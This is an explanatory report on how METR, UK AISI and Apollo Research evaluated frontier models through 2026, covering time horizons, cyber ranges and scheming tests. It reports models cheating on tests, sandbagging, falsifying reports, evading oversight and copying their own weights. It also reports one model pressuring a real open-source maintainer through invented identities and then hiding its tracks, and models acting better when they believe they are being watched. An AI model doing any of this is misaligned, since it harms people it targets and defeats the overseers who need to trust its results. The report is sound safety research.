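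A short time horizon supports that conclusion only if the measurement is sound. The model might have underperformed on purpose, or OpenAI might have known of abilities that METR's tasks would miss. METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating.

METR also asked OpenAI to respond to an "assurance checklist" of assertions about matters that outsiders could not test. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading.

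METR had little means of checking OpenAI's answers. But a written answer to a specific question is more useful than a general assurance, because a leak or later investigation could prove it false. The checklist also showed which parts of METR's argument came from testing and which depended on trusting OpenAI.

METR relied on the same argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later in 2025. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because it believed that no change in the model's design or training mattered for the risk.

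### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

By June 2026 cheating had become a much bigger problem. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought. It also supplied instructions for setting up its Codex scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran the model on its standard tasks and got three very different time horizons, depending on how it handled the runs in which it had caught the model cheating.

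| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

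Each way of scoring these runs has a problem. Suppose six runs at a task produce three honest solutions, one honest failure and two cheats. The success rate is 50% if the cheats count as failures, 83% if they count as successes and 75% if METR leaves them out. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out inflates the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve.

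Leaving them out also removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour estimate was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the 71-hour estimate was based on too little data. The 11.3-hour figure depended heavily on how well METR could spot cheating and how it decided to count it. Any cheating METR missed would have made that figure too high. METR also thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

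The strict figure is probably the most relevant to a customer, since a program that only appears to work is a failure. It may be less suitable for judging danger, because a model that can find and extract a hidden answer has shown a real skill, though not the one METR meant to test. A safety evaluator therefore has reason to report the cheating itself, as METR did, as well as a horizon that counts cheating as failure.

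METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, and on the long-term trend. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed incidents through internal monitoring and shared them, so METR thought the company would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. However, as METR recognised, catching obvious misbehaviour is weak evidence that a company could catch a model that hides it well. In some of the incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models appeared to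 behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Running out of long tasks

Even if a model never cheats, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If it solves nearly all of them, its success rate doesn't drop to 50% even on the longest tasks, and METR can't distinguish a long time horizon from an even longer one.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks that it estimated would take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old set. It also repaired or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which changed somewhat. By February, METR (2026) reported that it needed new tasks to keep up.

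In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test set were that long, and METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's horizon precisely. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, a sample of five has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, an error of that size changes the implied horizon about threefold. Running each task six times reduces the error less than using six times as many tasks would, because a model often passes every run of a task or fails them all. The shorter tasks also contribute to the fit, but they provide little information about a model that nearly always solves them.

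The estimates were imprecise even before models reached that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve. In a March note, METR (2026) found that capping the length of tasks at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also suggested that the published 80% horizons were perhaps 20% too low, though the correction needed could be anywhere from zero to a 50% increase.

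Having few tasks also makes a benchmark easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that, at the time, only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. A developer could try to get those successes by training its model on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. METR keeps some tasks private, but that doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones.

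Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour, even if nobody failed or gave up. Models may also improve considerably before METR finishes the work.

### Harder tasks in November 2026

On 20 November, METR published results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried the same tasks.

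Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. METR's original estimate was seven months for the period since 2019, or roughly a threefold increase a year, although it thought progress might have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024.

The new results fit reasonably well with the strict score for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours in late June, improving at the November rate, would have reached about 29 hours by 20 November. This is only weak support for the 11.3-hour figure, because the tasks were different and the original interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. But the new results do make a 270-hour horizon in June look implausible.

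METR also tested work that a computer cannot easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade them. The researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

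These abilities are improving too, though. METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR cannot simply extend the time-horizon method to this kind of work, because without a reliable score it has no success rate to fit a curve to.

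Developers can train models more easily on tasks where a computer can mark the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to mark, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. It matters a good deal whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to work like this.

### Tidy tasks and real work

The most serious objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and nobody has to consult a colleague or understand ten years of old code. METR agrees with much of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's daily work, and that the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks. They also do substantially worse when METR judges the overall quality of their work, not just whether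 it passes automatic tests.

METR replies that the trend may still hold in fields where the horizons are longer or shorter. In July 2025 it used less detailed data to estimate horizons in other fields, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

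Critics can now draw on more data from the developers themselves. On 18 November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal data with horizons extrapolated from models' ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

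Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. Naam reports that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, METR's reply about the trend fails as well. A constant 33-fold gap would be less damaging than it looks, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach the same horizon on real work about 18 months later.

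The evidence so far covers only a few months at two companies, so it is too early to say. For now, METR's 27-hour figure is best read as a result for self-contained technical problems. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace an employee would learn more from tests on its own work, like the ones Hong ran at Epoch AI.

### Human times and the choice of scaffold

The human times are another source of error. METR says it probably overestimates how long the tasks would take an expert who already knew the project, because the people it hires start with almost no context. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelance contractor two hours.

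Another error has the opposite effect, lowering the models' horizons. METR averages only people's successful attempts, which leaves out those who gave up or got the answer wrong and might have needed much longer. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

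ErnestScribbler also examined what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the new tasks have a similar spread, the true value behind a 27-hour estimate could be from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate.

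The trend could still be biased if more skilled people tended to attempt the harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

Even accurate human times might not measure difficulty evenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct. Some of the growth in earlier models' horizons may have been easier to achieve than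 it appeared, but the problem matters less for recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

The scaffold also affects the result. METR tries to limit this effect by using the development set to choose a scaffold for each model. The candidates include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, and ReAct, a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. This guards against an obviously poor match, but a better scaffold might still improve the model's performance. The time horizon METR reports therefore depends on the scaffold and token budget as well as the model, and a developer with a better scaffold and a larger token budget could get a longer one.

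### What it adds to a developer's table

Models may soon score near the maximum on the tests in a developer's benchmark table. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, though in practice the supply of long tasks limits how high it can be measured. It also lets readers compare models from different companies and years on one scale, without relying on each company's choice of tests and settings.

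The review for cheating may be even more valuable. An automatic scorer will usually accept an answer that a model obtained by exploiting the scorer, and readers cannot detect this from the table of results. Developers can do the same review, but readers cannot assume that they did unless the developers publish how many successes they rejected and why.

A time horizon cannot confirm a number in the table, because METR runs different tasks. It may also arrive too late to help someone decide whether to believe an announcement, since a measurement usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some models. Its results page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. The page's last logged update was from 8 May when Metavert read it on 6 October 2026.

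## Testing dangerous capabilities for a government: UK AISI

UK AISI's best-known results of 2026 came from testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. As part of a government, it can get expertise and money that METR and Epoch AI would struggle to match. But it has no more legal right than they do to see a model before release.

### Expertise without powers

State evaluators can bring national security knowledge to their tests, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued when explaining its approach. For cyber tests, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC reviewed the design of AISI's hardest simulated network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

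As part of the government, AISI can also alert the officials who would have to respond to a threat more directly than a nonprofit could. In July 2026, models being tested tried to attack real people. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the NCSC and other authorities the same day.

AISI also benefits from government backing, which The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts at £360 million. The article reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

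AISI gets access to models by agreement with their developers. AISI's published organisational updates include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the developer disagree about the model's safety.

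On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official, who explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI got its access back after 17 days.

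In October, the British government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Such a law would help against a reluctant company, but it might do much less if the company's own government had told it to wait.

### Claude Mythos Preview

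Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release, saying it was too powerful. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) when explicitly told to.

The announcement was both a warning and good publicity. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) recounts that reactions ranged from calling it marketing hype to calling it a major shift. AISI published its own results six days later.

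AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data, the flag. AISI sorts these challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt.

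Each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, where they must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

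A model's success rate on individual tasks doesn't reliably predict whether it will complete the range. If a model had an independent 73% chance of passing each of 32 steps, and had to start again after any failure, it would finish about once in 24,000 tries. But real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails. The range also tests whether the model can keep track of a long operation and recover from mistakes.

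Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The model failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment.

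In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The higher score on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more over a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A customer or regulator who relied on the April result would therefore have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which still had the same model name.

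AISI confirmed only part of Anthropic's claim. It found that the model could find and exploit weaknesses and carry out a long attack without human help. It did not confirm that the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software, because AISI had planted the weak route through The Last Ones. Whether the model was too dangerous to release also depended on who would have used it and how well their targets were defended.

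The ranges were also easier than many real targets. The model began with access to the network, there were no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A model that sets off many alarms might finish this simulation but be removed from a real network within minutes. But Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get better results.

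### The same tests for every developer

AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its charts of results on the easier challenges go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022. AISI can give models from different companies the same challenges and token limits, whereas developers often take the figures for competitors in their system cards from other sources.

Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as exceptional, but within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on the same AISI tests. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

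GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview means little. AISI first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and its two published scores for that model differ by more than the lead. Repeated runs or a change in the set of challenges could explain that difference. The gap of nearly 20 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is much harder to explain this way.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, a measure similar to METR's time horizon. In May it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Six months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above even the faster trend.

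AISI limited every model in that analysis to 2.5 million tokens so that their scores could be compared. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit increasingly understates what they can do, but raising it only for new models would exaggerate the rate of progress. When AISI wants to measure a model's full ability, it sets a much higher limit, such as the 100 million tokens on the ranges. Because the limit varies between tests, scores are only comparable if they were obtained under the same one.

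Cheating also complicates the comparison. In July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is harder to define in these evaluations than in METR's programming tasks, because much of hacking is finding a route the designer did not intend.

### An attack on real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, states that the staff found a model under test had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

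AISI had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both choices were common in the field and help evaluators find out the most a model can do.

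In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these incidents, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

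The runs affected one another, which makes the rate of nine in 43 hard to interpret. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so the security staff caught the traffic through general monitoring, three days after the behaviour began.

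Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of seeing the alert. AISI disabled access to the models for all users later that day. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. It also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

AISI had given the models the internet access they used, so they had not escaped. Anthropic had separately disclosed four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it by accident, which Anthropic attributed to a misconfiguration. Accidents like these call for better equipment checks, but AISI had to reconsider its deliberate policy of allowing internet access.

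AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after making the changes described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access instead of treating it as the default. AISI also promised to do more to check that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

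After these changes, a model tested without internet access may do worse than it would in the hands of a real attacker, who can go online. The pause also stopped the British government from running its riskiest cyber tests for about eight weeks, while developers were releasing new models.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations for AISI to examine whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently carried out attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar but less prominent behaviour.

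If a model says it believes that nobody in a simulation is real, that therefore does little to excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model appears to know that it is in one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognised the test. But in September AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

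### A network with no planted weakness

AISI's latest OpenAI results come from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI did not deliberately include a way in, so a model had to find one the designers had missed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and had expected it to remain difficult for some time.

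| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

News coverage concentrated on GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect, and it is still alarming. Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some uncertainty about the true success rate, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

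To get into the network, the models formed hypotheses about it, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI found this striking and had not seen models do it on its ranges before.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI says a model qualifies if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI considers that its results support the rating, and they mainly concern the second criterion. OpenAI had already acknowledged the danger, so this was a less demanding check than testing a claim that the model was safe.

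Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it.

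Zero Energy had automated defences but, like The Last Ones, no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the version OpenAI sells to the public. The internet connection was also off, unlike in the July tests.

Results from another outside tester help answer the question about defenders, at least for the older model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was 52%, about the same as Sol's 51%. If evasion scores predict how well a model can hide from a security team, GPT-6 Astra improved least in the area where AISI's tests have their largest gap.

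Irregular also found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI tested different targets, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict, and Zero Energy's accidental head start may also have mattered. The disagreement complicates OpenAI's threshold, because whether a model meets it depends on how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened".

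### The American evaluator and Chinese models

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is much smaller than AISI, and The Star reported that it would receive about $10 million in 2026. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing models, and that year AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

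In July 2026 the British and American governments published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete working attack. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Because CAISI is an American agency with an interest in that conclusion, the involvement of a second government makes it more credible, although Britain is an American ally.

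In its own studies of Chinese models, AISI looks at how long closed models keep their lead. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In July AISI estimated that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

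A newer Moonshot model fits that estimate. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, while Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so this result is little evidence of how Mythos 5.2 would compare with the Astra models.

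AISI does not need a developer's permission to test a model once its weights are public. But by then other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer recall the model.

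## Testing for deception: Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests whether a model will deceive its developer or user when deception would help it reach a goal. It has caught several leading models doing this since 2024. Results that show no deception have become harder to interpret, because newer models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo declined to assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because of this problem.

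### A goal and a reason to hide it

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes how Apollo tested o1, one of the first reasoning models. Apollo instructed the model to pursue a particular goal strongly, then gave it a task to complete by itself at a command line. While working, the model came across clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else.

The model could then give up its goal and do what the developer wanted, pursue its own goal openly, or use what it had learned about the developer's wishes to pursue its goal in secret. Apollo counts only the last of these as scheming.

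In one scenario, the model found memos supposedly written by its developers. According to the memos, the model was misaligned and a new model would soon replace it. It could accept this and carry on with its task, or scheme by trying to copy its own weights elsewhere and overwrite the new model. The memos and weights were fake, so nothing could escape. o1 attempted the copy in 2% of cases.

Apollo also questioned the model afterwards, to help distinguish deception from error. A model that had merely misunderstood its task would have little reason to lie about it. Of the runs in which o1 had misbehaved, it denied what it had done or made up an explanation in 99%.

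A model's chain of thought can provide better evidence of intent, since it may contain an explicit plan to deceive. OpenAI did not let Apollo see o1's chain of thought, so Apollo prompted the model for short summaries of its reasoning. These summaries are weaker evidence because a deceptive model could leave out the incriminating parts.

### The first results, in December 2024

Apollo published its study of "in-context scheming" in December 2024. "In-context" means that the model learns of its goal, and of the conflict with its developer, from the material it is given, so it does not need to have picked up a secret aim in training. Apollo tested six models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal, according to *Scheming research*, its list of its own work. The models that deceived included o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini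 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

OpenAI's card gives these rates for its own models:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | under 1% |
| Tried to copy its weights | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

Apollo had told the models to pursue their goal strongly, which explains much of the deception but not all of it. When Apollo gave o1 a goal without urging it on, the model still secretly altered data about a third as often as it did with the urging (last column). Companies also write forceful instructions for their own AI agents, so deception that comes from obeying such instructions could still cause harm.

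Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, because the model seemed too weak at working independently. But the tests were not designed to measure that risk directly. OpenAI also pointed out that the tests did not represent typical use.

The study also found that in 37% of scenarios, o1 did what its developers wanted while it thought they were evaluating it, then returned to its own goal once it thought they had released it with little oversight. This result became more important later.

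### Advice not to release Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo's examples, in which the model tried to write worms (programs that spread copies of themselves), fabricated legal documents, and left hidden notes for future instances of itself.

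Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company, although it did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong post *notes on claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic's response that the findings largely matched its own. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour, though not all, to a fault it had not yet fixed in that snapshot. The model was much too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business or developer gives a model.

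This explanation is plausible, since Apollo's scenarios usually give the model its goal in the instructions. If it is right, the problem was excessive obedience, and the model had few hidden aims of its own. The advice against release would be sound either way, because anyone with access could have written a harmful system prompt.

A positive result like this one shows that a particular version of a model will deceive people in a particular setting, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether the released version has the same fault. Apollo's list mentions only the early snapshot of Opus 4, so outsiders would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic to know whether the fix had worked.

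OpenAI's models appeared to improve over the same period. Apollo found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less than o1, and that GPT-5 deceived less than o3. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* still gives examples of GPT-5 submitting falsified measurements to auditors to hide a breach of regulations, and breaking explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. GPT-5 also deliberately did badly on tests when a good score would have led to the removal of abilities it needed for a long-term goal. It regularly reasoned about what a test was for, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

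### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo and OpenAI examined that possibility in a joint study published in September 2025. They tried to reduce scheming with deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. They measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that they used dozens of scenarios and saw scheming-like behaviour in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

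The training substantially reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them. Some of the reduction might have come from models getting better at spotting the tests, so the researchers needed to know whether spotting a test changed a model's behaviour.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's chain of thought partway through a run and let the model continue. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

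This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. The starting rates differ, presumably because only one set of runs already contained thoughts about testing. If so, removing those thoughts made o3 behave almost exactly as badly as it did in the runs that never contained them. Even when the researchers inserted the thought that it was being tested, o3 still acted covertly in almost a fifth of runs.

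### Why a clean result became weak evidence

The o3 experiment shows how evaluation awareness can make a model look better than it is. The size of the problem depends on how often a scheming model would recognise a test and behave well.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that Apollo's tests would catch nine schemers out of ten. If honest models always pass, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 1%. Now suppose that a schemer also has an 80% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout. It would then pass 82% of the time, and a clean result would only lower the estimate from 10% to about 8%.

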